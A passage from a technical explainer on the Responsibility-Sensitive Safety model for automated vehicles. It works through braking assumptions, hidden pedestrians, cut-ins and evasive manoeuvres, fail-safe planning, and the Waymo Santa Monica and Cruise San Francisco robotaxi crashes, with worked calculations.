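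Regulators have already chosen a few such numbers. The IEEE overview cites a German rule that lets an automated vehicle assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², or about 1.02 g. It also cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping that classes any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The base example's b of 0.5 g is just below that threshold, but the 0.7 g setting is above it, so a vehicle using that setting would make an emergency manoeuvre whenever it had to brake for a short gap. According to IEEE, these were the only such assumptions in regulation as of January 2022.

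A regulation can set how hard a vehicle may assume the car ahead will brake, but the car ahead may be able to brake harder. Under the German limit, the ego vehicle in the base example would keep a gap of 53.0 m. If the car ahead had one of the emergency braking systems that reach 1.5 g, the ego vehicle could still hit it at about 36 km/h while complying with both RSS and the regulation.

Regulators could enforce the assumed limit by capping how hard cars can brake. Koopman and colleagues warn that too strict a cap would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes. For example, a car travelling at 90 km/h that starts to brake 35 m before a person in the road stops with about 3 m to spare if it brakes at 1.0 g. If its brakes were capped at 0.8 g, it would hit the person at 31 km/h.

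## When people or vehicles are hidden from view

A vehicle with accurate sensors and good brakes still can't respond to a child standing behind a parked van, because cameras and lidar can't see through the van. The vehicle may already be in a dangerous situation that it hasn't detected. The ordinary rules cover only responses to road users the vehicle has detected, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include a separate rule for hidden ones.

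In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the *exposure time* is the first moment when nothing blocks the line between the ego vehicle and the other road user. From then on, the ordinary rules apply. If the danger threshold came earlier, the vehicle has already used up some of the distance it needed. Drivers who hit someone who was hidden from view often say they couldn't see the person, and the usual answer is that they should have been more careful. The limited-visibility rule is meant to define how careful a vehicle has to be.

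### Why RSS doesn't assume the worst everywhere

The most cautious vehicle would assume that every hidden spot contains a road user moving at the worst possible speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this approach because such a vehicle could hardly drive. For example, it would never pull out onto a main road at a junction where a building blocks the view, because however far away a hidden car might be, it could be approaching too fast to stop in time.

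Motorways pose a similar problem, because the car ahead may hide a stationary one. At 30 m/s, a vehicle that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, so it would have to stay at least that far (1.5 seconds) behind every car it followed. If it took half a second to respond, it would need 60 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that drivers commonly keep much less than 45 m.

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the vehicle must allow for a road user in any hidden spot, moving at any possible speed, unless that would imply an "unreasonable situation". A situation can be unreasonable because of speed or improper behaviour.

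The speed test uses the hidden road user's average lengthwise and sideways speeds between the danger threshold and the exposure time. If either average falls outside a set range, the situation counts as unreasonable and the vehicle may assume it won't happen. The ranges can depend on the location on the map, who has priority and other conditions. The paper doesn't propose any values for them.

A situation is unreasonable because of improper behaviour if two road users could never have got into it had both made the proper response. The vehicle may also assume that such situations won't happen, but it must respond if one comes into view.

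### What the vehicle may assume

At the blocked junction, the assumed speed of the hidden car determines whether the vehicle can pull out. Suppose the vehicle can see 40 m along the main road, where cars take half a second to respond and then brake at 5 m/s². If it may assume that they drive at no more than 50 km/h, any car still out of sight can stop in about 26 m, so pulling out is safe. A car doing 70 km/h would need about 48 m, and would hit the merging vehicle at about 31 km/h if it were still in the way. The merging vehicle would have complied with the rule, because the rule also requires the car on the main road to stay within the assumed speed where others can't see it.

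A vehicle changing lanes on a motorway also has to make assumptions about cars beyond the range of its rear sensors. With the limits from the base example, a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s needs a gap of 77 m to a car approaching from behind at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and 114 m if that car is travelling at 35 m/s (126 km/h). If its sensors reach 80 m to the rear, it can change lanes only if it may assume that nobody out of range is driving much faster than 108 km/h.

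For a car hidden behind a parked bus, sideways speed matters more. The car might pull out across the ego vehicle's lane, even at a distance that would be safe if the ego vehicle could see it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that pulling out like this is not safe by common sense, because the hidden car's driver didn't make sure of being seen. They therefore let the ego vehicle assume a limit on the hidden car's sideways speed, so that it doesn't have to slow down much when passing the bus.

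The formal rule treats a child behind a parked car the same way. The vehicle "can assume that the occluded pedestrian will not perform a cut-in", meaning that the child won't suddenly enter its path. Readers of Mobileye's 2023 description of RSS would probably expect a stricter rule. That description opens with a driver who has the right of way but covers the brake pedal anyway, and so avoids hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The formal rule may allow the vehicle to ignore that same pedestrian until the exposure time.

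The sideways limit determines how much the vehicle may ignore. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, and the paper sets higher speed limits for hidden road users who have priority, so a regulator could reasonably require vehicles to allow for some movement into the road. But a limit of zero would also fit the paper's wording.

A stationary car hidden by the car ahead is a case of improper behaviour. The ego vehicle may assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from anything in front of it. If the car ahead can always stop in time, and the ego vehicle can always stop behind it, the ego vehicle never reaches the hidden car. The assumption fails when the car ahead swerves away at the last moment.

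In the base example, suppose the leader swerves and reveals a stationary car 59.5 m ahead of the ego vehicle (the 44.5 m gap, 5 m for the leader's length and another 10 m). With the weakest response the rules permit, the ego vehicle hits the stationary car at about 56 km/h. If it holds its speed during the response time and then brakes at 0.8 g, it stops 7 m short of the car. Koopman and colleagues list this manoeuvre, known as a cut-out, among the real events that can violate RSS's assumptions, citing a test protocol from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme.

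Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that a crash may have "no clear responsibility" when the ego vehicle made a permitted assumption and the lead vehicle didn't make its proper response but also didn't hit anyone.

They still claim that no collisions happen if everyone follows the limited-visibility rule, because all road users then behave as if they could see one another. Their proof is an induction on the distance between two road users. They argue that two road users who are very close must see each other. If two who are farther apart can't, they argue that a third must be between them and that it responds properly to both.

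The written proof doesn't cover the paper's first example, a junction where a building blocks the view, because a building isn't a road user. The claim probably holds there too. If everyone stays within the assumed range of speeds and allows for a hidden car travelling at any speed in that range, each car leaves enough room for the other. The paper doesn't include this argument, which would work only if both cars assumed the same range.

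### A child 10 metres ahead

Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars 10 m in front of the vehicle. The vehicle holds its speed for a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s². If x is the distance at which the child becomes visible, the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop in time is:

v = √(b²ρ² + 2bx) − bρ

For 10 m, this gives 7.8 m/s, or about 28 km/h. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 6.9 m before it starts to brake, which leaves 3.1 m.

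| Speed when the child appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 28 km/h | No collision |
| 30 km/h | 12 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 46 km/h |

Stronger brakes help little at 50 km/h. Braking at 0.8 g instead of 5 m/s², the vehicle would still hit the child at 43 km/h, because it covers most of the 10 m before it starts to brake. Its initial speed matters far more. Even 28 km/h is slightly too fast under the strict RSS rules, which allow for the vehicle accelerating during the response time. If it accelerates at 0.3 g, the highest safe speed falls to 23 km/h.

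Whether the limited-visibility rule requires the vehicle to slow to 28 km/h depends on how fast it must assume a hidden child can move. Suppose the child starts 1 m from the vehicle's path. A 5 m long vehicle travelling at 50 km/h clears the gap between the parked cars 1.1 seconds after the child could first become visible.

| Assumed top speed of a hidden child towards the road | Time to reach the vehicle's path | Speed the rule allows |
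|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cut-in) | Never | 50 km/h |
| 0.9 m/s (slow walk) | 1.1 s, just after the vehicle has passed | 50 km/h |
| 1.4 m/s (normal walk) | 0.7 s, as the vehicle arrives | 28 km/h |
| 3 m/s (run) | 0.3 s | 28 km/h |

A small increase in the child's assumed speed, from a slow walk to a normal one, therefore almost halves the permitted driving speed. Intermediate speeds such as 40 km/h don't help, because the vehicle can neither pass before a walking child reaches its path nor stop in time. If the vehicle moves over so that the child is 2 m from its path, it can pass at 50 km/h even if it must allow for a normal walk, though not for a run.

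The 10 m distance is an assumption. A row of parked cars has many gaps, and the vehicle may be only 5 m from a gap when a child comes into view there. From that distance, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at 18 km/h or less.

The rule limits how fast a hidden person or vehicle is assumed to move, but it doesn't account for how likely it is that anyone is there. An RSS vehicle must slow down if a hidden child could reach its path within those limits, even at three in the morning, but it may ignore the possibility if the child would have to exceed them, even outside a school. The definition allows the limits to vary with place and conditions, so a regulator could set different ones for these two cases. However, the rule sets no threshold for how likely an event must be before the limits have to include it.

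Rough arithmetic shows why likelihood matters. Driving 1 km at 28 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes 56 seconds longer. If a child ran out like this once in a million kilometres, slowing down everywhere would add about 650 days of travel time for each collision avoided. If it happened once in a thousand kilometres, it would add about 16 hours. Many people would accept 16 hours of added travel time to avoid hitting a child at 46 km/h, but almost nobody drives as though they would accept 650 days. These frequencies are invented, but any choice of limits for hidden pedestrians implies a judgement about how much delay is acceptable to avoid a collision.

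### When a rolling ball should slow the car

Koopman and colleagues want the vehicle to make this judgement from its surroundings. It would choose among μODDs, the small regions they also use for ice and slopes, according to how likely it is that a child will run out:

- In the middle of the night the likelihood is low, so the vehicle can drive at a normal speed.
- If children are nearby, it is medium.
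- If a ball rolls into the street, a child will probably follow, and the vehicle should slow to a very low speed.

The same method covers other events. After a World Cup match, for example, the vehicle should take more care around the stadium, where people may step out from behind parked cars.

Koopman and colleagues also explain why a vehicle can't be maximally cautious everywhere. If it assumed that every parked car hid a child waiting to jump out at the worst moment, "we'd have gridlock 24 hours a day". This is a sound objection to a blanket rule, but it doesn't justify ignoring hidden children everywhere, because they are likely to appear on only a small part of the road network.

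But using context weakens the guarantee. If the vehicle estimates that a child is unlikely to appear and drives at 50 km/h, the proof for its chosen region doesn't cover a child who does appear. Koopman and colleagues are more critical of planners that use predictions about hidden obstacles throughout, such as the one Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer described in 2018, because the probabilities tend to rule out a firm guarantee. Unless the vehicle drives very slowly, any method of accounting for a child behind a parked car requires some use of probability.

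### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo isn't known to use RSS, so the crash doesn't test RSS. But it does raise the question of how fast a vehicle should drive past an obstruction when children are nearby, which the limited-visibility rule must cover.

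NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the most detailed official account, though its findings are preliminary. At about 8:30 a.m., the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly behind the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

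The speed limit there was 25 mph (40 km/h), but a 15 mph (24 km/h) zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h), and says the difference demonstrates the car's "material safety benefit". The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the initial speed but give no impact speed, so the other two figures come from Waymo alone.

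The difference would matter to a pedestrian because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, the car reacted better than an attentive person would have from the same speed and position.

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that Waymo's comparison begins when the child becomes visible and leaves out the care a driver should already have been taking. A child emerging from between vehicles at drop-off time is common there, so a careful driver would expect it. Koopman makes the same argument about a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days earlier. If someone has just parked on a busy shopping street, a careful driver might slow down or move over before the door opens.

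Koopman adds in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would also show what the child was doing before she emerged.

Koopman contrasts a careful human with a robot that drives "obliviously" at the posted limit, but the essay predates the NTSB's findings, which qualify this criticism. The Waymo car was traveling 8 mph below the limit. It may have been driving cautiously, or it may still have been accelerating after the turn.

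By Waymo's own figures, a slightly lower speed would probably have prevented the collision. For a given strength of braking, a car's braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. That difference is 253 (289 − 36) for slowing from 17 to 6 mph, but only 225 for stopping from 15 mph. A car doing 15 mph would also have travelled less far before it started to brake, so with the same reaction time and braking, from the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching her.

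This doesn't prove that the Waymo car was driving too fast, because nobody could have known where the girl would appear. If she had been a metre closer, 15 mph might have been too fast as well. But 15 mph was the legal limit just down the street, and a driver who had kept to it for another 40 feet could have avoided her with reflexes no better than the Waymo car's.

An RSS vehicle could have complied with the rule and still done worse. If its assumed limits did not allow for a child running out from between the queuing cars, it could have driven at the full 25 mph. It would then have hit her at about 21 mph (35 km/h). This estimate uses the response time and braking from the 10 m example and assumes she appeared at the distance implied by those values and Waymo's two speeds. A limit that allowed for a running child would have required the vehicle to slow down.

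Waymo has since published a model of human driving that could address Koopman's objection. Its older model estimates when an attentive driver would react to a conflict. Waymo (2026) announced the successor, the Reference Driver, in June, after publishing the research with Delft University of Technology in *Nature Communications*. The new model simulates how a careful driver updates beliefs as a scene develops, handles uncertainty about what others intend, and chooses between braking and swerving. It is based on the idea that drivers act to minimise surprise, and Waymo says it can also reproduce how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict.

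Koopman found that anticipation was missing, but Waymo's announcement gives no results for pedestrians hidden from view and doesn't apply the model to Santa Monica. A useful test would be to start the simulation at the turn into 24th Street, with the queue of cars in view and the girl still hidden, and measure how fast the Reference Driver goes. Academic researchers could try this, because Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence.

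The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation will examine whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the children present. It covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of software and will also examine how they are meant to behave around schools, including whether they keep to posted speed limits. NHTSA's opening summary described the vehicle that hid the girl as double-parked, but the NTSB later found from video that it was queuing at a stop sign. The correction could affect how much caution seems reasonable, because a double-parked car outside a school suggests that children are getting out more than a queue at a stop sign does.

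The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary findings on 3 March, and it was still investigating all aspects of the crash. Both federal investigations were still open in June, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026).

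## When no available action avoids the crash

A vehicle that perceives everything correctly, brakes as designed and keeps every safe distance can still be unable to avoid a crash. The no-collision proof assumes that the vehicle starts in a safe state, and another driver can suddenly end that state. The fifth RSS rule then requires an evasive manoeuvre if a permitted one exists, so the protection it gives depends on which manoeuvres RSS permits and how often one is available.

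### Inevitable collision states

*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a robot eventually collides with an obstacle, whatever path it follows. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s towards a wall 20 m away needs 39 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², so it will crash if it can't steer around the wall. *The region of inevitable collision* shows that the region where a collision is inevitable grows with the square of the speed. At half the speed, the car needs only 10 m to stop.

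A careful driver can stay far enough from a wall to avoid hitting it, but another road user can make a crash unavoidable even if the vehicle did nothing to cause it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives the example of a road user who abruptly swerves in front of a vehicle, leaving the vehicle no way to avoid a collision.

To avoid every state in which a crash is inevitable, a vehicle would need to know how everyone else will move. Fraichard describes two ways to cope without that knowledge. The vehicle can allow for every position others might reach, but within seconds those positions cover the whole road and leave no safe path. Or it can plan with probabilities, which lowers the risk but can't provide a formal guarantee. The states to avoid are also hard to compute. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations are either too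 cautious or fail to give a proper guarantee, and in general no method can ensure safety forever.

RSS makes the problem manageable by assuming limits on what other road users will do. Fraichard prefers a weaker guarantee, under the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." One example is *passive motion safety*, which guarantees that the vehicle will be at rest if a collision happens. It requires no knowledge of what others will do, and if everyone kept to it, nobody would collide. But it is impractical on a motorway. A car travelling at 25 m/s needs 3.6 seconds to stop, assuming a half-second response and braking at 8 m/s², while a neighbouring vehicle 1.5 m to the side, drifting towards it at 1 m/s, can reach it in 1.5 seconds.

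### A cut-in 10 metres ahead

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s when a car doing 15 m/s moves into its lane 10 m ahead. The gap closes at 10 m/s. After a response time of 0.5 seconds, 5 m remain, and the ego vehicle must slow by 10 m/s before the gap closes, which takes 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m/s² of braking. If it can brake at only 8 m/s², it hits the other car at a relative speed of √(10² − 2 × 8 × 5) = 4.5 m/s, or about 16 km/h.

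A few metres make a large difference:

| Gap when the car enters | Braking needed after 0.5 s | Result with 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 50 m/s² | Impact at 33 km/h |
| 8 m | 16.7 m/s² | Impact at 26 km/h |
| 10 m | 10 m/s² | Impact at 16 km/h |
| 12 m | 7.1 m/s² | No collision |
| 15 m | 5 m/s² | No collision |

Steering doesn't help much at 10 m. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² of acceleration in total, even the best steady mix of braking and steering moves the ego vehicle only about 1.1 m sideways, little more than half a car's width, before it reaches the other car.

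The collision is still avoidable when the car enters the lane, because a vehicle that braked at that instant would need to decelerate at only 5 m/s². For a vehicle that can brake at up to 8 m/s², the collision becomes inevitable 0.375 seconds later, when the gap falls below 6.25 m. A vehicle with a half-second response time will not have started braking by then.

The example also assumes that the ego vehicle responds only once the other car is in its lane. Most cut-ins give more warning. Under the earlier illustrative limits, and leaving out the small margin, if the other car drifts across at a steady 1 m/s, the sideways gap becomes unsafe about 1.3 seconds before the car reaches the ego vehicle's path. The cars are then 23 m apart lengthwise. Even if the ego vehicle waits half a second for the other driver to correct the drift and takes another half second to respond, 13 m remain, and braking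 at 3.8 m/s² avoids the crash. The crash becomes unavoidable mainly when the other car swerves abruptly, appears from behind a lorry, or drifts in a way that the software classifies as ordinary weaving.

### What counts as an evasive manoeuvre

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the fifth rule in three steps. They begin with a deliberately simple *naive prediction*, which assumes that the other road user keeps its current acceleration. If it is slowing down, it keeps slowing until it stops, then remains stopped.

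An evasive manoeuvre is a planned movement, lasting a set time T, that avoids a collision if this forecast is right. By the end of it, the situation must also no longer be dangerous. The manoeuvre is legal if it meets two further conditions:

- At the start, its accelerations respect the vehicle's basic proper response to every other road user.
- Throughout, its sideways acceleration stays within the assumed limit, and it neither brakes harder than B nor accelerates harder than a.

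The vehicle must make an evasive manoeuvre only if the other road user has already failed to follow its own proper response and a legal manoeuvre exists. Otherwise, the vehicle must follow only its basic proper response.

These conditions exclude some actions that would prevent a crash. In the 10 m cut-in, a car with excellent brakes could narrowly avoid the collision by braking at 10 m/s². But with B at 0.8 g, or 7.85 m/s², braking that hard isn't legal under RSS, even if the road behind is empty, so the ego vehicle has no duty to do it.

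The planning time T has a similar effect, and the definition leaves its value open. In the 12 m cut-in, the ego vehicle can avoid the other car by braking at 0.8 g. But the gap only becomes safe again about 2.5 seconds after the cut-in, once the ego vehicle has slowed to about 9 m/s and dropped back a little. If T were 2 seconds, braking wouldn't qualify as an evasive manoeuvre. A regulator would have to set T along with the braking limits. Otherwise, developers could choose a short T to reduce the number of crashes their vehicles must avoid.

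### When the prediction is wrong

A driver who has just cut in may well brake, for example because traffic ahead is slowing. In the 15 m cut-in, the naive prediction is that the other car will continue at 15 m/s, so braking at 5 m/s² seems sufficient. After one second of braking, the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 2.5 m behind the other car. If the other driver now brakes at 0.8 g, the ego vehicle hits the car at a relative speed of 18 km/h, even if it matches that braking instantly.

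Braking at 0.8 g from the start of the manoeuvre would have reduced the impact to about 8 km/h. The fifth rule accepts either response, because both avoid the predicted collision. It doesn't require the vehicle to keep anything in reserve in case the prediction is wrong. The vehicle can update its prediction many times a second, but this doesn't help once a crash is inevitable.

### When every escape breaks a rule

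A swerve needs free space beside the vehicle. If a car is close alongside, the basic proper response forbids the ego vehicle from drifting towards it, so the swerve isn't legal. But the definition checks these duties only at the start of the manoeuvre. A swerve may begin legally and bring the ego vehicle too close to another vehicle halfway through. The ego vehicle must then stop moving sideways, when it may be too late to avoid the crash by braking. A developer could close this gap by checking the whole manoeuvre in advance.

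Hard braking can lead to a rear-end crash. In the 12 m cut-in, the ego vehicle must brake at 7.1 m/s² to avoid the car ahead. Suppose another car is following 8 m behind at the same speed, and its driver takes a second to react before braking equally hard. Even if the ego vehicle slows only to 15 m/s, the following car hits it at a relative speed of about 19 km/h.

RSS still requires the ego vehicle to brake. Its duty to the car behind is not to brake harder than B, and 7.1 m/s² is within that limit. The common-sense rule is to avoid a crash "without causing another one", but the formal version checks only whether the manoeuvre respects the ego vehicle's own duties, not whether someone will hit the ego vehicle as a result. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of methods that prepare backup plans, raises the same concern about emergency manoeuvres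 in general, which might themselves provoke a collision when others break the rules.

Requiring the vehicle to consider the car behind would be difficult, because it might then have to choose between two crashes. RSS avoids such choices. Its duty to evade covers only manoeuvres that avoid the predicted collision, and it doesn't measure impact speed, injury or the number of people involved.

In the 10 m cut-in, braking at 0.8 g would reduce the impact speed from 36 km/h to about 17 km/h and remove almost four-fifths of the collision energy. But the evasive duty doesn't apply, because no legal manoeuvre avoids the crash, and the basic proper response to a cut-in requires only that the vehicle hold its line, not that it brake. A vehicle that hit the other car without braking would therefore comply with RSS.

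Shashua's worry that a vehicle might misjudge the severity of a crash is a good reason not to steer into one car to spare another, but it is not a good reason to avoid braking when the same two cars will collide anyway. RSS does not forbid such braking, so a developer can add it, as Uber did after the Tempe crash.

### Conflicts on crossing routes

On a motorway, the basic responses to different cars can't conflict as long as b is no greater than B. Junctions are harder because the routes have different shapes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on two overlapping routes. It must respond to one neighbour by continuing straight along the first route and to another by following the centre of the second, but it can't do both because the second route leads in a different direction.

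Responsibility-Sensitive Safety prevents conflicts between the responses required for different neighbours by measuring each response along the ego vehicle's own route and making every response a form of braking. The vehicle can slow its sideways movement in response to one neighbour and its forward movement in response to another at the same time. If it doesn't know which route another car will take, it must apply the response for every possible route.

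This works for the basic responses if the tyres have enough grip for braking and steering at the same time. The vehicle may still be unable to escape when someone else breaks the rules, because escaping may require it to accelerate.

Suppose the ego vehicle is crossing a junction at 10 m/s when another car runs a red light and will reach its path in 0.75 seconds. The rear of the ego vehicle must travel another 8 m to clear the other car's path. At a steady speed this takes 0.80 seconds, which is too long. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop it after about 6 m, still in the way. Accelerating at 0.3 g would get it clear in 0.72 seconds. But if the gap to the car ahead is also unsafe and the response time has run out, RSS requires the ego vehicle to brake and forbids it to accelerate, even if it could brake hard afterwards and stop behind the car ahead.

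In this case, the rules are consistent, but they permit the ego vehicle no action that would avoid the crash, so the fifth rule requires nothing more of it. Under the proposed resolution, the vehicle can therefore always obey its basic duties, but obeying them may not prevent a crash.

### Swerving instead of braking

In the original RSS paper, a car responds to a braking leader by braking, and swerving is only an extra. De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020), in *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, make swerving a standard response and calculate the gap it needs. They replace the simple moving points of RSS with a model of a car that must turn to move sideways, as a real car does.

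Swerving takes less distance than braking at high speed. If a car goes twice as fast, it needs four times the distance to brake but only about twice the distance to swerve, because moving one lane over takes roughly the same time at any speed. De Iaco and colleagues find that swerving needs less room above 8.1 m/s (29 km/h) with gentle braking of 2 m/s², and above 14.6 m/s (53 km/h) with braking of 4 m/s². At higher speeds, swerving shortens the required following distance by up to 42%.

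With the same comfort limits, the distances from the steering model differ by 0.7% to 7.7% from those of a more detailed model that includes tyre behaviour, which supports using the simpler model at ordinary speeds. Steering would save less distance for a vehicle that brakes harder, because the crossover speed, above which steering needs less distance than braking, rises with braking strength.

A following car also needs enough room to respond if the car ahead swerves and reveals another car that is already braking. De Iaco and colleagues therefore base the gap on the two cars ahead and double the response time for the farther one. Their proof covers a straight road where every vehicle keeps this new distance. It also assumes that no vehicle brakes and swerves at the same time, and that a vehicle that has changed lanes doesn't return to its original lane.

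A shorter following gap that relies on swerving is safe only while the lane or shoulder beside the vehicle is free. Once another car moves into that space, the vehicle may be too close to brake in time and unable to swerve. It would need to drop back before the space was taken. A shorter gap would be most useful in dense traffic, but that is also where the space is least likely to stay free.

### Keeping an escape plan ready

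Another approach is to ensure that an escape exists before the vehicle needs one. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff add a checking layer to the ordinary planner. The planner chooses a comfortable movement based on what other road users will most likely do. The checking layer then computes every position they could legally reach and finds the last moment when the vehicle could still avoid them all. From that point it plans a *fail-safe trajectory*, an emergency path to a state where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

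The vehicle may follow the comfortable plan only as far as that point, and only if the emergency path is ready. The proof is an induction:

1. The vehicle starts at a standstill and stays there until it has a verified plan.
2. While it follows one verified plan, it tries to verify the next.
3. If it succeeds, it switches to the new plan. If it fails, it completes the old one, including the emergency path.

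The emergency path may involve braking or swerving. For a swerve, Pek and Althoff calculate the time needed to enter the next lane as √(2y/α) + δ, where y is the sideways distance, α the sideways acceleration and δ the steering delay. With y = 3.5 m, α = 4 m/s² and δ = 0.5 seconds, the swerve takes 1.8 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the leader brakes at 0.8 g, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 13 m to swerve, compared with 36.4 m to brake at 0.5 g from a steady speed. The shorter gap again depends on the next lane being free.

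This method's advantage over RSS is that the vehicle always has a specific plan it has already checked. An RSS vehicle looks for an evasive manoeuvre only after another road user has broken the rules, and by then there may be none left.

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, which real drivers may not do. But their own guarantee has much the same limit, because it assumes that others obey traffic law. They say their predictions adjust when a driver misbehaves, which helps if the misbehaviour is visible early enough. If a car cuts the ego vehicle off without warning, however, they say the ego vehicle "would not be accountable". They also leave out cars following in the ego vehicle's lane, because those drivers must keep their distance.

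Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call this guarantee *legal safety*. They tested their verification method on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The vehicle carried out only safe movements, even when its ordinary planner ignored all other road users. This is good evidence that the checking layer can catch bad plans, but weaker evidence about safety when others behave illegally, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

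Fallback plans have also run on public roads, with safety drivers on board. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a machine-learned planner with a fallback layer that took over for about 7.9% of the driving time in central San Francisco. In one of the remaining failures, the planner had brought the vehicle close to the edge of its lane just as an oncoming car suddenly changed speed, and the fallback path passed uncomfortably close to that car. The fallback layer started from a poor position because it set no limit on how close the planner could drive to the lane edge.

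*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) keeps the same basic assumption. Its vehicle follows a "hopeful" plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, whichever of their possible movements other road users make. The safety argument requires that the vehicle start in a safe state and that its prediction include every possible movement. In practice, the method uses traffic rules to limit which movements it considers, so an illegal cut-in can still invalidate the fallback.

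### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. There is no sign that the car used RSS, but the crash is still a useful example because the impact and the dragging differ in whether the car could have avoided them.

According to the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, a human-driven Nissan first hit the woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise later wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". But the engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from both reports:

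- **4.8 seconds before impact:** The paths that the Cruise car predicted for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't consider that the two might collide.
- **2.9 seconds:** The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h). The Cruise car, travelling at 17.6 mph (28 km/h), didn't slow down.
- **0.78 seconds:** She entered the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead. The car was doing 18.4 mph (30 km/h).
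- **0.25 seconds:** The car sent its first braking and steering commands.
- **Impact:** The car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), having lost only 0.5 mph.

Whether the impact was unavoidable depends on the response time assumed for the car. From its speed and distance at 0.78 seconds, a car braking at 8 m/s² can stop in time only if its brakes take effect within about 0.28 seconds. With the half-second response used in the cut-in example, it would hit her at about 19 km/h. An RSS calculation with that response time would yield no evasive manoeuvre, but Exponent found that this car could have stopped, even allowing for the delay in its brakes. Exponent was working for Cruise, which makes its finding against the company more credible.

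The car also had earlier warnings. If it had started to respond when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, it could have stopped before the point of impact by braking gently, at about 1.6 m/s². Some people at Cruise called the need to foresee such an event "unrealistic". Few drivers could have predicted where she would land, but a driver who sees a person struck in the next lane can slow down without predicting that.

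RSS might not have required the car to slow down either. Its pairwise checks don't cover a collision between two other road users. The naive prediction also assumes that a pedestrian will continue as before, so it doesn't account for a car throwing her into another lane.

The car could have avoided dragging the woman by staying where it first stopped. It came to a stop 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over to reach a safer stopping place. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

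Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's findings that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. Koopman adds that a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't identify them as belonging to a trapped person. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again.

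RSS forbids a stationary vehicle to set off in a dangerous situation, but the car's software had not registered that she was there, so an RSS layer would probably have let it move. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff to assess the scene and not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it.

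## Why "not at fault" does not mean "not a cause"

If a vehicle hits someone while following every RSS rule, with error-free sensors and brakes that work as the calculation assumes, it is not at fault in the model. That is different from Mobileye's promise that the vehicle will never *cause* a crash, and from the vehicle not being legally at fault.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the vehicle at fault in the model? | Check whether it broke its proper response before the impact |
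| Did it cause the crash? | Work out whether the crash would have happened if it had acted differently |
| Is anyone legally at fault? | A court compares what each party did with the care the law requires, and may divide the fault |

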